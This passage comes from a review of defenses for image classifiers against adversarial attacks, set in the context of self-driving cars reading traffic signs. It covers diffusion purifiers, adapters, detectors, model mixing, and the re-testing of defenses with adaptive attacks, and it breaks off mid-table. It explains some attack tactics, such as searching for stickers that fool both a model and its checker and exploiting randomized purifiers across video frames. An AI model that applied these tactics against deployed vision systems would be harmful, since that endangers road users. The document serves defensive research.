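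Nie and colleagues support both halves of this account with proofs. They show that adding noise makes the overall collection of attacked images steadily harder to tell from the collection of clean ones. They also show that, with high probability, the distance between the purified image and the clean original is at most

‖δ‖ + C₁√(e^(2γ) − 1) + C₂γ,

where ‖δ‖ is the size of the attack, γ grows with t\*, and C₁ and C₂ are constants that do not depend on t\*. This limit is lowest at t\* = 0, when the purifier does nothing, so it describes only the damage that noise does and not the benefit. The other proof concerns whole collections of images. As Nguyen and colleagues note, it does not guarantee that a particular stop sign is still a stop sign after purification.

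Engineers find t\* by trial and error. In the CIFAR-10 tests, clean accuracy fell steadily as t\* rose, while robust accuracy rose and then fell. The best value ranged from 0.075 to 0.15 depending on the kind of attack, so it is hard to choose t\* before knowing what the attack will be. *TARO* (2026), a more recent purification method, is also motivated by this tradeoff between robustness and fidelity to the original image.

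### What purification achieves

The main evidence for DiffPure is that the same purifier worked against three kinds of attack on a CIFAR-10 classifier. One of them, spatial distortion, shifts parts of the image slightly instead of changing pixel values directly.

| Defense | No attack | l-infinity attack, 8/255 | l2 attack, budget 1 | Spatial distortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training against l-infinity attacks | 86.8% | 49.0% | 19.2% | 4.8% |
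| Adversarial training against l2 attacks | 85.0% | 39.5% | 47.8% | 7.8% |
| Adversarial training against spatial distortion | 86.2% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 53.9% |
| DiffPure | 88.2% | 70.0% | 70.9% | 55.0% |

Each adversarially trained network did well only against the attack it was trained on or a similar one. DiffPure, which was not trained on any attack, matched or beat all of these networks. However, *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) re-examined such defenses and found that the original tests had overstated their robust accuracy.

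Attacks on a system protected by a purifier are much more effective when they take the purifier into account. When Nie and colleagues calculated the attack from the classifier alone and then applied it to the protected system, accuracy was 89.6 percent, about the same as on clean images. When the attack took the purifier into account, accuracy fell to 70.6 percent. Under the same informed attack, accuracy was 39.9 percent with a denoising procedure that drew no new random numbers.

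DiffPure also lowers accuracy on clean images. The system in that test classified 89.0 percent of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with about 95 percent for ordinary networks in *VanillaBench*. This loss of about six points is close to the average loss from adversarial training. The purifier in *LightPure* lowered accuracy by about four points on CIFAR-10 but by less than 0.01 on a collection of German traffic signs, where the unprotected classifier scored 97.26 percent. Traffic signs have bold, standard designs, which may explain why purification barely affects accuracy on them.

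Nguyen and colleagues tried to avoid the trade-off by adding much more noise and then guiding the reconstruction toward the camera's image. They aimed for a result close to that image but not identical, because an exact copy would also contain the attack. When they kept guiding the reconstruction until the end, robust accuracy fell almost to zero. With better settings, the system reached 76.2 percent clean accuracy and 44.2 percent robust accuracy on ImageNet. They call the robust figure a record for both purification and adversarial training, but it is below the 46.7 percent average of the adversarially trained ImageNet models in *VanillaBench*, some of which are larger networks.

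A purifier also has to be trained on ordinary images from the setting where it will be used. Wu and colleagues tested DiffPure on CIFAR-10 images with spatial distortion. Accuracy was 71.9 percent with a diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10, but 0.6 percent with one trained on ImageNet. A carmaker would therefore need a purifier trained on road scenes. Khalili and colleagues trained their purifier without labels, so ordinary camera footage might be enough.

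This approach works poorly against some attacks. Nie and colleagues acknowledge that DiffPure cannot defend against changes in color. A sticker is large and easy to see, so noise strong enough to hide it would probably also hide much of the sign. Other defenses added after training cover parts of the image in turn or average the model's predictions on many noisy copies, and some of these methods come with robustness certificates.

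### Latency

DiffPure took 17.14 seconds to process one ImageNet picture on a V100, a data-center graphics processor, compared with 0.062 seconds for the classifier alone. A car traveling at 30 miles an hour covers about 750 feet in 17 seconds. Nie and colleagues call the method "inapplicable to the real-time tasks".

Later purifiers are much faster. On the newer H100 processor, Nguyen and colleagues measured 4.13 seconds for DiffPure and 1.08 seconds for their own method, which needs only 29 steps. *FMVP* (2026) cleans a short video clip in 1.44 seconds, compared with 35.91 seconds for one version of DiffPure on the same hardware. *DBLP* (2025) reports 0.2 seconds per image, using a fast network trained to imitate a slower process.

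*LightPure* comes closest to the conditions in a car. It adds noise once and removes it in a single pass, which takes about 200 milliseconds per frame on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer board for robots and vehicles. A camera that records 30 frames a second delivers a new frame every 33 milliseconds, so six more arrive while the purifier processes one. Six purifiers in parallel could keep up, but every answer would still be 200 milliseconds late. A car going 30 miles an hour moves almost nine feet in that time, before the planner begins to react.

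Those tests also used images of at most 64 by 64 pixels. A high-definition video frame of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels has about 500 times as many. The car could save time by purifying only the part of the frame that contains the sign, but the object detector would then have to find the sign in the unpurified frame.

*Efficient Model-Based Purification Against Adversarial Attacks for LiDAR Segmentation* (2025) describes a trial of a purifier in a demonstration vehicle with automotive-grade hardware. The purifier has over 99 percent fewer parameters than a competing one, but it cleans laser measurements, not camera images. Slow purifiers may be more useful away from the road. *ODPure* (2026), whose purifier takes about 15 seconds per image, suggests using it to clean training data and audit a system offline.

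### Plug-in modules

A plug-in module is a small network trained to work with one particular base model. CeTaD, a module that Wu and colleagues developed, sits in front of a frozen image classifier. It cuts the image into patches, turns each patch into a list of numbers, and passes the lists through a transformer, a type of network that relates the patches to one another. It then converts the result into a correction the same size as the image and adds it to the original. If D is the module and M is the classifier, the classifier's output for an image x is M(x + D(x)).

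The transformer comes from an existing model. One of the best results used BERT, a language model trained on English text. Wu and colleagues kept nearly all of BERT's weights and adjusted only the 36,864 numbers that rescale the signals inside it. For CIFAR-10, they trained these numbers on ten attacked images with their correct labels. The program calculated how the classifier's error depended on the module's output, then adjusted the module to reduce that error without changing the classifier. Training took 14 minutes on a single graphics processor.

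Under an l-infinity attack of 8/255, the module raised the classifier's accuracy from zero to 44.3 percent. Clean accuracy fell from 93.75 to 68.75 percent, which is 250 more mistakes in every thousand ordinary images. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how common attacks are. If a share p of all images is under attack, the module prevents more mistakes than it causes only when

44.3 × p > 25 × (1 − p),

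so p has to be above 36 percent. For the average adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network in *VanillaBench*, the same calculation gives about 12 percent, assuming that the ordinary network gets every attacked image wrong. Few cars will ever meet attacks that often. The calculation treats all mistakes as equally serious, however, and a misread stop sign at a junction may matter more than hundreds of harmless errors elsewhere.

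A version with a transformer trained on images kept 82.8 percent accuracy on clean images but only 30.3 percent under attack. Adding ten clean images to the training set raised the BERT version's clean accuracy to 76.8 percent and its accuracy under attack to 48.2 percent. The attacker in these tests knew the classifier but ignored the module, so accuracy would probably be lower against an attacker who took the module into account.

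Li, Du and Xu (2024), in *Harnessing Edge Information for Improved Robustness in Vision Transformers*, avoided the loss of clean accuracy with a different design. Their side branch, EdgeNet, takes a line drawing of the image made by a standard edge-finding program, extracts features from it, and feeds them into the middle of a frozen network. The idea is that outlines are harder to disturb than textures. With the branch, accuracy was 83.7 percent on clean ImageNet pictures and 48.8 percent under a five-step attack, compared with 80.2 and 15.5 percent for a network without it. The branch reduced speed from 636 to 543 images a second on a desktop graphics card.

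The attack in that test could change each pixel value by at most 1/255, a quarter of the usual limit for ImageNet. Li and colleagues also retrained the base model's final layer and used attacked images in training, so EdgeNet, like Elytra, falls between an added layer and built-in robustness.

Plug-in modules are poorly suited to a carmaker that buys its model as a sealed component. Training CeTaD requires gradients from the classifier, and EdgeNet needs access to the model's inner layers, but the supplier of a sealed component provides neither. A purifier needs only the camera's image, so it is the easiest of these protections to add.

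### Detection and rejection

An attack detector leaves the image as it is and decides whether the car should trust it. It calculates a score for each image and rejects the image if the score is on the wrong side of a threshold. *Detection of Adversarial Attacks in Robotic Perception* (Sharawy, Nakshbandi and Grigorescu, 2026) describes several possible scores. The simplest is the model's confidence in its answer, but this is often unreliable because an attack can make the model very confident in a wrong answer. Another score measures how the remaining confidence is spread over the other categories. A third compares the network's internal representation of the image with its representations of known images with the same label. For example, the representation of an image labelled as a speed limit sign should be similar to those of known speed limit signs.

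Feature squeezing, one of the methods reviewed in *Pulling Back the Curtain* (Mizrahi, Lapid and Sipper, 2025), instead compares the model's outputs for an image and a simplified copy of it. The detector can make the copy by, for example, reducing the 256 levels of each color to eight bands of 32. If an attacker has changed a pixel value from 120 to 124, both values fall in the band from 96 to 127 and the change disappears. Large shapes remain visible. If the model labels the original "speed limit" and the copy "stop", the disagreement suggests an attack. The method needs only the model's outputs, so it can work with a sealed component.

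Mizrahi and colleagues built a detector by attaching small networks to the inner layers of a frozen classifier, 16 of them in one case. They train these networks on clean images to place each class tightly around its own center. An attacked image tends to drift away from the center as it passes through the layers, and a final program combines the measurements to decide whether the image was attacked. The training uses no attacked images, so the detector is not limited to attacks that its designers already know.

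The designer must then choose the threshold. A stricter one catches more attacks but rejects more ordinary images. A camera recording 30 frames a second produces 108,000 frames an hour, so a false-alarm rate of 1 percent means 1,080 false alarms an hour, or one every 3.3 seconds. To get only one false alarm in ten hours of driving, the designer needs a rate below one in a million frames.

The problem is worse when attacks are rare. Suppose a car meets one attacked sign in 10,000 hours of driving, the sign is in view for three seconds, and the detector flags it in all 90 frames. Over the same period, a false-alarm rate of 1 percent per frame produces 10.8 million false alarms, or 120,000 for every correct one. It would soon be reasonable to ignore the alarms, whether they go to a driver or a fallback system.

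One remedy is to wait for several alarms in a row. If false alarms in successive frames were independent, three in a row would happen about once in a million frames, or roughly once every nine hours. The real rate would be much higher because successive frames show almost the same scene, so low sun, a dirty lens or an unusual sign that triggers one false alarm will probably trigger the next. Waiting for two more frames also delays the response by 67 milliseconds.

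The car's response to a rejection should depend on what other information it has. If it rejects a single frame, it can keep using the objects it was already tracking, since little changes in 33 milliseconds. If the alarms continue, it can ignore the camera's reading of the sign and rely on a map or another sensor. It can also slow down to gain time, ask a human driver to take over, or stop in a safe place if there is no driver. Each step disrupts the journey more than the one before, and the last few carry their own risks. Sudden braking on a highway can cause a crash, and an inattentive driver may need several seconds to take over.

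Rejection also gives the attacker another goal. Someone who cannot make a car misread a sign may still be able to set off the detector on purpose and stop traffic. This is usually less dangerous than a missed stop sign, but it means a detector can merely replace a safety problem with a reliability problem.

### The independent checker

Safety engineers have a broader argument for added layers, drawn from systems such as aircraft controls. They divide a task between a doer and a checker. The doer can be complicated and hard to verify because the checker can reject its output. The checker, which only has to decide whether that output is acceptable, is simple enough to test thoroughly. In a car, the doer might be the neural network and planner that propose a path. The checker might confirm that the path stays clear of every object the laser sensor has measured and that the car has room to brake.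 If the path fails, a simpler fallback takes control.

With a checker and fallback in place, engineers need to show only that these will catch the network's dangerous mistakes, not that a network with millions of weights is always right. They can also update the network without rebuilding the safety argument from scratch.

If the doer fails in 1 of every 100 cases and the checker independently misses 1 in 100 of those failures, both would fail together in only 1 of every 10,000 cases. A single network would have to fail a hundred times less often to match that rate, which is far beyond what adversarial training has achieved.

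But the calculation assumes that inputs arrive at random, so it gives no protection against an attacker who searches for ones that work, even if the model and the checker fail independently. Suppose that out of a million possible stickers, 10,000 (one percent) fool the model, and 100 of those (one percent again) also get past the checker. A sticker picked at random defeats both only once in 10,000 tries. An attacker who can test stickers on a copy of the system will pick one of the 100 that work, and that sticker may succeed nearly every time on the road. An attacker who knows both components can also search for a single change that both raises the model's error and lowers the checker's alarm score.

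In practice, the doer and the checker are rarely independent. If the checker is another neural network that uses the same camera and similar training data, it may rely on the same fragile features, and an attack on the doer may also work on the checker without extra effort.

Supporters of the pattern reply that the checker should use a different sensor, preferably one that works on a different physical principle. A printed sticker changes the colors a camera records but barely changes the time a laser pulse takes to return or the way a metal sign reflects radar. The attacker then needs one object that misleads both sensors from many distances and angles. Fewer attacks are possible, and each is harder to find and build, provided the car compares the sensors' conclusions before merging their data.

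Combining a camera with lidar does not rule out physical attacks. Khalili and colleagues cite a 2021 paper, *Invisible for both camera and lidar*, on attacks against systems that use both sensors. A second sensor is also limited to checking what it can measure. Lidar and radar can confirm that something solid is in the road, so they are good at catching a pedestrian or vehicle that the camera model has missed. They reveal much less about what is printed on a sign. If a sticker makes the camera model read "stop" as "speed limit 45", the car may have nothing to check the answer against except a stored map, which will be wrong if the sign is new.

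## The case for combining the two

Some researchers look for a middle way between added layers and adversarial training from the start. A developer can briefly train a finished model against attacks, or put an added layer around a model that is already robust.

### Elytra's security patches

Neddo and colleagues compare further training to the way companies fix an operating system, by sending out a small patch when someone finds a flaw and leaving the rest alone. Elytra's patches are low-rank adapters, pairs of thin matrices A and B whose product AB is added to a frozen weight matrix W. When a new attack appeared, a carmaker would train an adapter and send it to cars already on the road.

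The team tested the idea on two image classifiers, Google's ViT and Microsoft's Swin, which have 86 and 88 million parameters. The researchers took versions pretrained on ImageNet and trained them further on 56,521 pictures of traffic signs, cropped from street photographs and sorted into 21 types. They then attacked the classifiers with a single-step attack, a ten-step attack, AutoAttack, and square and circular adversarial patches pasted into the image files. For each attack, they trained a separate adapter on the attacked images. The table gives some of the results for ViT.

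| Adapter in use | No attack | AutoAttack | Square patch | Circular patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.74% | 73.65% | 89.14% | 94.33% |
| Trained on AutoAttack | 98.99% | 97.92% | 93.57% | 97.28% |
| Trained on circular patches | 99.07% | 77.50% | 98.30% | 98.77% |
| All five, trained separately and merged | 59.30% | 53.97% | 52.31% | 54.41% |
| All five, trained in sequence | 99.42% | 98.37% | 98.70% | 99.18% |

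The adapter trained on AutoAttack raises accuracy under that attack by 24 points. The adapter trained on circular patches raises it by less than four, although it works almost as well on square patches as on circular ones. An adapter therefore protects against attacks similar to the one it was trained on, but not reliably against other kinds. Protection generalized better with Swin, where the circular-patch adapter raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 83.37 to 91.76 percent.

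A car needs protection against all these attacks at once. When Neddo and colleagues trained the adapters separately and averaged them, most pairs worked well, but merging all five cut ViT's clean accuracy to 59.30 percent. Each adapter had been fitted to the original weights, so their changes interfered when combined. The researchers avoided this by training the adapters in sequence, each on a model that already contained the earlier ones. Reversing the training order made almost no difference.

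However, training the patches in sequence makes them less convenient. An engineer who wanted to remove the second adapter would probably have to retrain the later ones, because they were trained with it in place.

The savings in training time and trained parameters are still large. Neddo and colleagues report training up to 15 times faster than retraining. They also report that an adapter has 99.7 percent fewer trained parameters (63.6 million fewer) than a model trained further with three layers frozen.

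### What the Elytra tests measured

Elytra's training goal resembles that of adversarial training but has an important difference. In simplified form, it is

min over Δ of E[ L(θ + Δ, x + δ\*, y) ], where δ\* is the δ in S that maximizes L(θ, x + δ, y).

Δ is what the adapter adds to the original weights θ, and the other symbols mean the same as in the formula for adversarial training. The formula measures the error of the patched model, θ + Δ, but calculates the attack δ\* against θ alone. Since θ never changes, the program can make all the attacked images before training the adapter.

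Neddo and colleagues present this as a game in which the attacker has already moved. They cite Danskin's theorem in support, but the theorem applies only to the worst attack on the current weights, and δ\* is that attack only at the start, when Δ is zero.

Their paper describes no new attack on the patched model in testing either. The 97.92 percent figure therefore appears to measure how well the patched classifier reads images made to fool the unpatched one. The patch would help against someone reusing an old attack, but the figure is little evidence of protection against an attacker who has a copy of the patched software.

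Accuracy under attack can depend heavily on whether the attack also targets the adapter. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness Feature Adapter for Efficient Adversarial Training*, inserted a similar adapter into a frozen CIFAR-10 classifier. The adapter is a small network that learns to pass on the robust part of the classifier's internal signals and hold back the fragile part. As with Elytra, the training attacks target the frozen classifier, but here they alter its internal signals instead of the image. The system classified 92.8 percent of images correctly when AutoAttack targeted only the frozen classifier, but 2.5 percent when it targeted the classifier and adapter together.

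Wu, Guo and colleagues consider the weaker attack realistic because many base models are public and a developer could encrypt the adapter. A carmaker would then have to keep the adapter secret in every car it sells.

The strength of the attacks on Elytra is also in doubt. The paper's appendix gives the usual budget of 8/255, at which AutoAttack normally defeats an undefended classifier almost every time. In *Robust image classification with multi-modal large language models*, Villani, Maljkovic and colleagues (2025) attacked the same ViT design at that budget after ordinary further training on four other image collections. Its accuracy was between 0 and 0.5 percent, whereas the unpatched sign classifier kept 73.65 percent.

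The bold designs of traffic signs may make them harder to disguise, but are unlikely to explain a gap of more than 70 points. An error in scaling or saving the attacked images could have weakened the attack. A weak attack might also explain why every adapter raised clean accuracy. Adversarial training usually lowers it, but training on mildly altered images is a common way to improve an ordinary classifier.

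### Attacking the model as it changes

Adversarial fine-tuning starts from a finished model but otherwise works like adversarial training, generating new attacks against the current weights at every step. The results are less impressive than Elytra's but more meaningful. In *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training*, Wang, Ding and Wang (2026) took a ViT classifier trained normally on ImageNet and fine-tuned all its weights on attacked CIFAR-10 images. The fine-tuned model reached 85.0 percent accuracy on clean images and 43.6 percent under a 20-step attack at 8/255.

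SAFT aims for the same robustness while changing far fewer weights. It first runs through the training images once and ranks the weights by how strongly the error under attack depends on them. It then trains the top 5 percent and freezes the rest. On ViT, SAFT beat fine-tuning all the weights under each of the four attacks tested. It also beat low-rank adapters trained with fresh attacks by about three points on both clean and attacked images, using 3.1 million trainable parameters compared with the adapters' 4.7 million.

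Wang, Ding and Wang argue that robustness depends on a small set of weights. When they set the top 5 percent of weights in a robust model to zero, its accuracy under attack fell from 43.6 to 3.7 percent. Its clean accuracy also fell, from 85.0 to 29.8 percent, so these weights matter for more than robustness. Setting a random 5 percent to zero lowered each measure by only three or four points.

Robustness also depends on which layers are retrained. In *Identifying Layers Susceptible to Adversarial Attacks*, Siddiqui and Breuel (2021) reset some of a network's layers and retrained them on fresh attacks while keeping the rest frozen. Retraining the early layers produced considerable robustness, but retraining only the late ones did not. In a small network for CIFAR-10, the benefit leveled off after the first seven layers. On ImageNet, the middle layers were important as well.

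This may be because attacks distort the network's internal signals. By the fourth block of an ordinary ImageNet network, the signals from attacked images hardly overlapped with those from clean ones. The remaining layers received signals unlike any in their ordinary training, and retraining those layers did not help because the attack had scattered the signals so much. This may partly explain why the adapter of Wu, Guo and colleagues failed, since it works on signals that several frozen stages have already processed. That explanation would not apply to Elytra, which places adapters throughout the network.

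Training fewer weights saves memory but not much time. Zhao and Bagchi (2025), in *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?*, timed the further training of a Swin classifier on a data-center graphics processor:

| Weights trained | Ordinary images | Images under a seven-step attack |
|---|---|---|
| All | 2.26 hours | 13.50 hours |
| Final layer only | 0.71 hours | 11.98 hours |

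Nearly all the extra time goes into generating the attacks, which requires a pass through the whole network no matter which weights are frozen. Zhao and Bagchi cut the time to about a quarter by using single-step attacks, which lowered robust accuracy by an average of 0.4 points at a budget of 4/255 and 1.4 points at 8/255. Single-step attacks often fail when training starts from scratch, but they worked here at the usual budgets, probably because the Swin model had already been adversarially trained on ImageNet.

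When the starting model is this robust, changing less of it can work better. The researchers adapted the model to recognize dog breeds and tested it with AutoAttack at 4/255. Accuracy was 32.4 percent after training all the weights and 56.6 percent after training only small adapters and the final layer. On flowers, training all the weights did better, with 64.6 percent compared with 57.0 percent for adapters. ImageNet contains many dogs, so the model probably already had most of the robust features it needed for them. Traffic signs are less like ImageNet's pictures, so a carmaker might have to change more of the model.

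### Robust fine-tuning of CLIP

Fine-tuning CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, is attractive because training it from scratch is so expensive. According to *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026), AutoAttack reduces the original CLIP's average accuracy from 62.03 to 0.05 percent with a perturbation budget of only 1/255.

One method, FARE, trains CLIP's image encoder to represent an attacked image much as the original encoder represented the clean one. *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* (2026) compares the two encoders on 15 image datasets not used in fine-tuning. FARE raised average accuracy under a 100-step attack at 1/255 from 7.9 to 30.9 percent, but lowered average accuracy on clean images from 62.5 to 58.3 percent.

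The protection fades quickly against larger changes to the image. Two other methods tested in *Finetune Like You Pretrain* averaged about 18 percent accuracy under attack at 2/255 and 4 percent at 4/255. A bigger encoder helps. In *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (2026), one fine-tuning method averaged 14.0 percent accuracy under attack at 2/255 with a smaller version of CLIP and 30.2 percent with a larger one. Average accuracy on clean images also rose, from 37.5 to 53.4 percent.

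These results are well below the 60.0 percent that *Double Visual Defense* reports at 4/255 for a model trained against attacks from the start. But that figure is for ImageNet alone, while the fine-tuned models were tested on many less familiar datasets. Fine-tuning also takes far less computing power, so it may be the only realistic choice for a company that wants a robust CLIP model but cannot afford to train one from scratch.

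### Rejecting images when two models disagree

A protective layer can also be added around an adversarially trained model. The adapter of Wu, Guo and colleagues worked much better on such models than on an ordinary classifier. With one robust CIFAR-10 network, it raised accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 from 67.9 to 72.2 percent, even though the attack targeted the whole system, including the adapter. Clean accuracy fell by less than a point. The size of the gain is uncertain, because accuracy under a simpler 100-step attack fell slightly, from 74.7 to 73.7 percent. The adapter may have made AutoAttack less effective without making the system harder to fool to the same degree.

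Villani and colleagues' defense, Multi-Shield, uses CLIP to check a classifier's prediction. Multi-Shield turns each category into a short caption, such as "Picture of a dog", and CLIP scores how well each caption matches the image. The system returns the classifier's prediction if the highest-scoring caption names the same category, and rejects the image otherwise. Neither model needs retraining.

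The next table shows the results under AutoAttack at 8/255, with averages for the robust classifiers. An unaware attacker targets only the classifier, while an informed one also tries to make CLIP agree with the wrong answer. A rejection counts as correct on attacked images and as an error on clean ones.

| Classifiers | Clean, alone | Clean, with Multi-Shield | Attacked, alone | With Multi-Shield, unaware attacker | With Multi-Shield, informed attacker |
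|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary, CIFAR-10 | 94.8% | 92.7% | 0.0% | 91.8% | 20.4% |
| Five robust, CIFAR-10 | 88.8% | 87.0% | 59.4% | 91.6% | 62.7% |
| Four robust, ImageNet | 73.9% | 66.2% | 21.6% | 88.5% | 27.3% |

Against an attacker unaware of the defense, Multi-Shield seems to work equally well with ordinary and robust classifiers on CIFAR-10. With the ordinary classifier, however, all the successes were rejections, not correct classifications. A car using that system could detect that its camera image of a road sign was unreliable, but it could not identify the sign. With one of the robust classifiers, the system classified about 66 percent of attacked images correctly, rejected another 27 percent, and misclassified about 7 percent. The car would then need its fallback much less often, which is a good argument for combining a robust model with a detector.

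The informed attacker largely removes the advantage of the added layer. On CIFAR-10, Multi-Shield rejected less than 1 percent of this attacker's images, because the attack usually made both models give the same wrong answer. With robust classifiers, Multi-Shield added about three points on CIFAR-10 and six on ImageNet, but it reduced clean accuracy on ImageNet by more than it added, almost eight points. Still, rejecting a good image may do less harm than misreading an attacked one if the car has another source of information.

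CLIP is the weak component, because an attack on it alone succeeds every time. Villani and colleagues suggest training it adversarially, and the fine-tuned versions of CLIP would be an obvious starting point.

Some results with ordinary classifiers look much better. On Caltech-101, a collection of images of everyday objects, one network's accuracy under the informed attack rose from 0.3 to 71.3 percent. With a ViT classifier instead, it was 39.2 percent. The 71.3 percent figure is surprising because either model fails almost completely on its own. Fooling both at once is harder to compute, and the attack may have missed adversarial examples that a better one would find.

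### Mixing an accurate model with a robust one

Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *MixedNUTS*, address the main objection to adversarial training, its cost in clean accuracy. They run an ordinary classifier and a robust one on the same image and combine their probabilities:

mixed = (1 − α) × ordinary + α × robust.

The number α is between one half and one, so the robust model has at least as much weight as the ordinary one. MixedNUTS depends on a difference in how confident the two models are when they make mistakes. Robust classifiers tend to be much more confident when they are right than when they are wrong, even under attack, but an attack can make ordinary classifiers extremely confident in a wrong answer. MixedNUTS therefore ignores the ordinary model's confidence and gives that model's top answer a probability of one.

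The robust model's top answer then becomes the final answer whenever it leads every other category by more than (1 − α)/α. With α = 0.8, the lead has to exceed 0.25. Suppose a clean sign shows 80, and the robust model assigns 0.45 to "30" and 0.40 to "80". If the ordinary model predicts "80", that label scores 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.40 = 0.52 and "30" scores 0.36, so the ordinary model corrects the mistake. Now suppose an attacked stop sign makes the ordinary model predict "speed limit", while the robust model assigns 0.7 to "stop" and 0.1 to "speed limit". The final answer is still "stop", which scores 0.56 against 0.28 for "speed limit".

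To improve the combination, Bai and colleagues transform the robust model's scores before mixing them. The transformation increases the top class's lead over the runner-up when that lead is large and reduces it when it is small. It has only three adjustable numbers, and a program finds good values for them and α by trying 512 combinations, which takes less than ten seconds on a laptop. The program must first attack the robust model on about 1,000 images, which took roughly an hour for CIFAR-100 on one graphics processor and almost three hours for ImageNet.

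On CIFAR-10, mixing raised clean accuracy from the robust model's 93.27 percent to 95.19 percent and lowered accuracy under AutoAttack from 71.07 to 69.71 percent. On CIFAR-100, where robust models lose the most clean accuracy, mixing raised clean accuracy by 7.86 points and lowered accuracy under attack by 0.87 points. On ImageNet, it removed about 12 percent of the errors on clean images and lowered accuracy under attack by about one point, to 58.5 percent.

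These figures come from attacks adapted to the defense. Giving the ordinary model's top answer a probability of one destroys the gradient, which could have made the mixture look more robust than it was. Bai and colleagues therefore calculated the attack on a smooth substitute and partly bypassed the score transformation. Without the bypass, measured accuracy on CIFAR-100 would have been 42.97 percent instead of 41.80. AutoAttack's only gradient-free component found no further failures, which suggests that the gradient-based ones were working properly.

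For most uses, the exchange is a good one. If a share p of images is under attack, the CIFAR-10 mixture makes fewer mistakes than the robust model alone as long as

1.92 × (1 − p) > 1.36 × p,

or p is below about 59 percent. On CIFAR-100 the limit is about 90 percent. Engineers can also shift the balance toward clean or robust accuracy later without training either model again.

Using two networks increases the number of parameters for CIFAR-10 from 267 million to 500 million and the computation per image by 25 percent. Size alone does not explain the benefit, however. Bai and colleagues separately trained a single robust network as large as the mixture, and it did no better than the smaller robust network. They suspect that its training schedule was wrong for its size.

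MixedNUTS has so far been a method for image classifiers, which return one set of probabilities per picture. Object detectors return lists of boxes, and two detectors may disagree on how many objects are in the scene. Before combining the two outputs, an engineer would have to match the boxes and decide what to do with an object that only one detector found.

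## Whether added layers withstand an attacker who knows about them

Some added layers protect a model well only when the attacker doesn't account for them. For example, when AutoAttack targeted an ordinary classifier together with the adapter of Wu, Guo and colleagues, the classifier failed almost completely. Critics think this is typical, and that many layers make attacks harder to calculate without making the model harder to fool. Supporters answer that models with some recent layers keep much of their accuracy even when the attacker knows about the layer. Since 2017, researchers have re-tested dozens of defenses, including several that relied on training.

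### How a layer can hide a weakness

Suppose, for example, that a layer uses feature squeezing's bands of 32 color levels and replaces each pixel value with the middle value of its band. A pixel value that rises from 110 to 111 stays in the band from 96 to 127, so the base model receives the same number. The gradient is zero for nearly every pixel, so an attack that follows the gradient gets no information about how to change the image.

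Adding a layer that rounds pixel values into bands 32 levels wide does not make the model safer. Raising a value from 125 to 128 moves it into the next band, and the base model then receives a number 32 levels higher. An attacker who can change each value by up to 8 levels can move about half of all possible values into a neighboring band. The right combination of these changes may still fool the model, and an attacker may find it without the gradient.

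This is gradient masking. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes three ways a defense can cause it. Some layers contain steps with no usable gradient, like the bands above. Others use random numbers, so the gradient changes every time. A third group repeats so many steps on the image that the gradient shrinks to almost nothing or becomes enormous.

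Testers can often get around a layer that has no gradient by approximating one. A purifier's output looks much like its input, so they run the image through the real layer but calculate the gradient as if the layer had left the image unchanged. This makes each step of the attack slightly wrong, but over many steps the errors usually matter little.

Athalye and colleagues also list warning signs of masking: one-step attacks succeed more often than many-step attacks, attackers who don't know the model do better than those who do, larger changes to the image don't raise the success rate, and attacks with no limit on the size of the change sometimes fail. These signs suggest that the attack was too weak, so the measured robust accuracy is probably too high.

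### Averaging over random numbers

Most diffusion purifiers add fresh random noise to every image, so a change that fools the system once may fail the next time. Testers therefore average the gradient over several noise samples. Averaging over 20 samples, a common choice, shrinks the random part of the gradient by a factor of about 4.5 (the square root of 20) and keeps the part common to all samples.

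*DiffHammer* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) found that an attack that takes a plain average over all purifications can also be ineffective, and that concentrating on the vulnerable ones gave better results.

Testing a random defense only once per image can overstate its strength. Suppose an attacked image fools the system 30 percent of the time. A test that purifies each image once will usually count that image as a success for the defense. But an attacker who submits it ten times has a 97 percent chance of fooling the system at least once, and when a car films a sign at 30 frames a second, the attacker gets ten tries in a third of a second.

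If the car purifies 11 frames with independent noise and takes a majority vote, this attack succeeds only about 8 percent of the time. But voting makes an attack more effective if it already fools the system more than half the time. For example, an attack that succeeds on 60 percent of single frames would succeed in about 75 percent of votes.

### What re-tests found

Detectors were among the first defenses to fail. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) shows how to bypass ten detection methods and reports that many defenses missed attacks even when the attacker knew nothing about the defense. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) reports successful attacks on feature squeezing, including a version that combined several ways of simplifying the image, and on a combination of other detectors. The combinations were not much harder to beat than their parts.

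Athalye and colleagues examined nine defenses from ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference, and found that seven relied on masked gradients. They broke six of the seven completely and the other partly. The four of these seven that they tested on CIFAR-10 kept between 0 and 9 percent accuracy.

The other two defenses were training methods. Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training kept 47 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack, in line with its original claims. Cascade adversarial training, which trains a second network partly on attacks made against a first, kept only 15 percent, even though the attacker was allowed perturbations only about half as large.

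By 2020, nearly all developers of new defenses were testing them with adaptive attacks. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) chose 13 defenses from leading conferences and got past every one, though no single method would have worked on them all. Most of the defenses gave no more protection than a comparison model. The successful attacks were simpler than the ones the developers had tried. A common mistake among developers was to reuse an attack that had beaten an earlier defense without adapting it to the new one.

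Several of those 13 defenses changed the model or its training. One of them, k-winners-take-all, keeps only the strongest signals in each layer and sets the rest to zero. Small changes to the image then make the output jump, which masks the gradient just as an added layer might. Some other defenses combined a new idea with adversarial training but were less robust than adversarial training alone, because the attack used in training was too weak. The evidence therefore favors adversarial training with strong attacks, generated anew during training, over both added layers and other kinds of training.

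In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) re-tested nine defenses that do extra calculations on each incoming image to clean the image or adjust the model. The table shows five of them on CIFAR-10, at an l-infinity budget of 8/255.

| Defense | What it does | Computing time, relative to the base model | Robust accuracy first reported | Robust accuracy in the re-test | Base model alone |
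|---|---|---|---|---|---|
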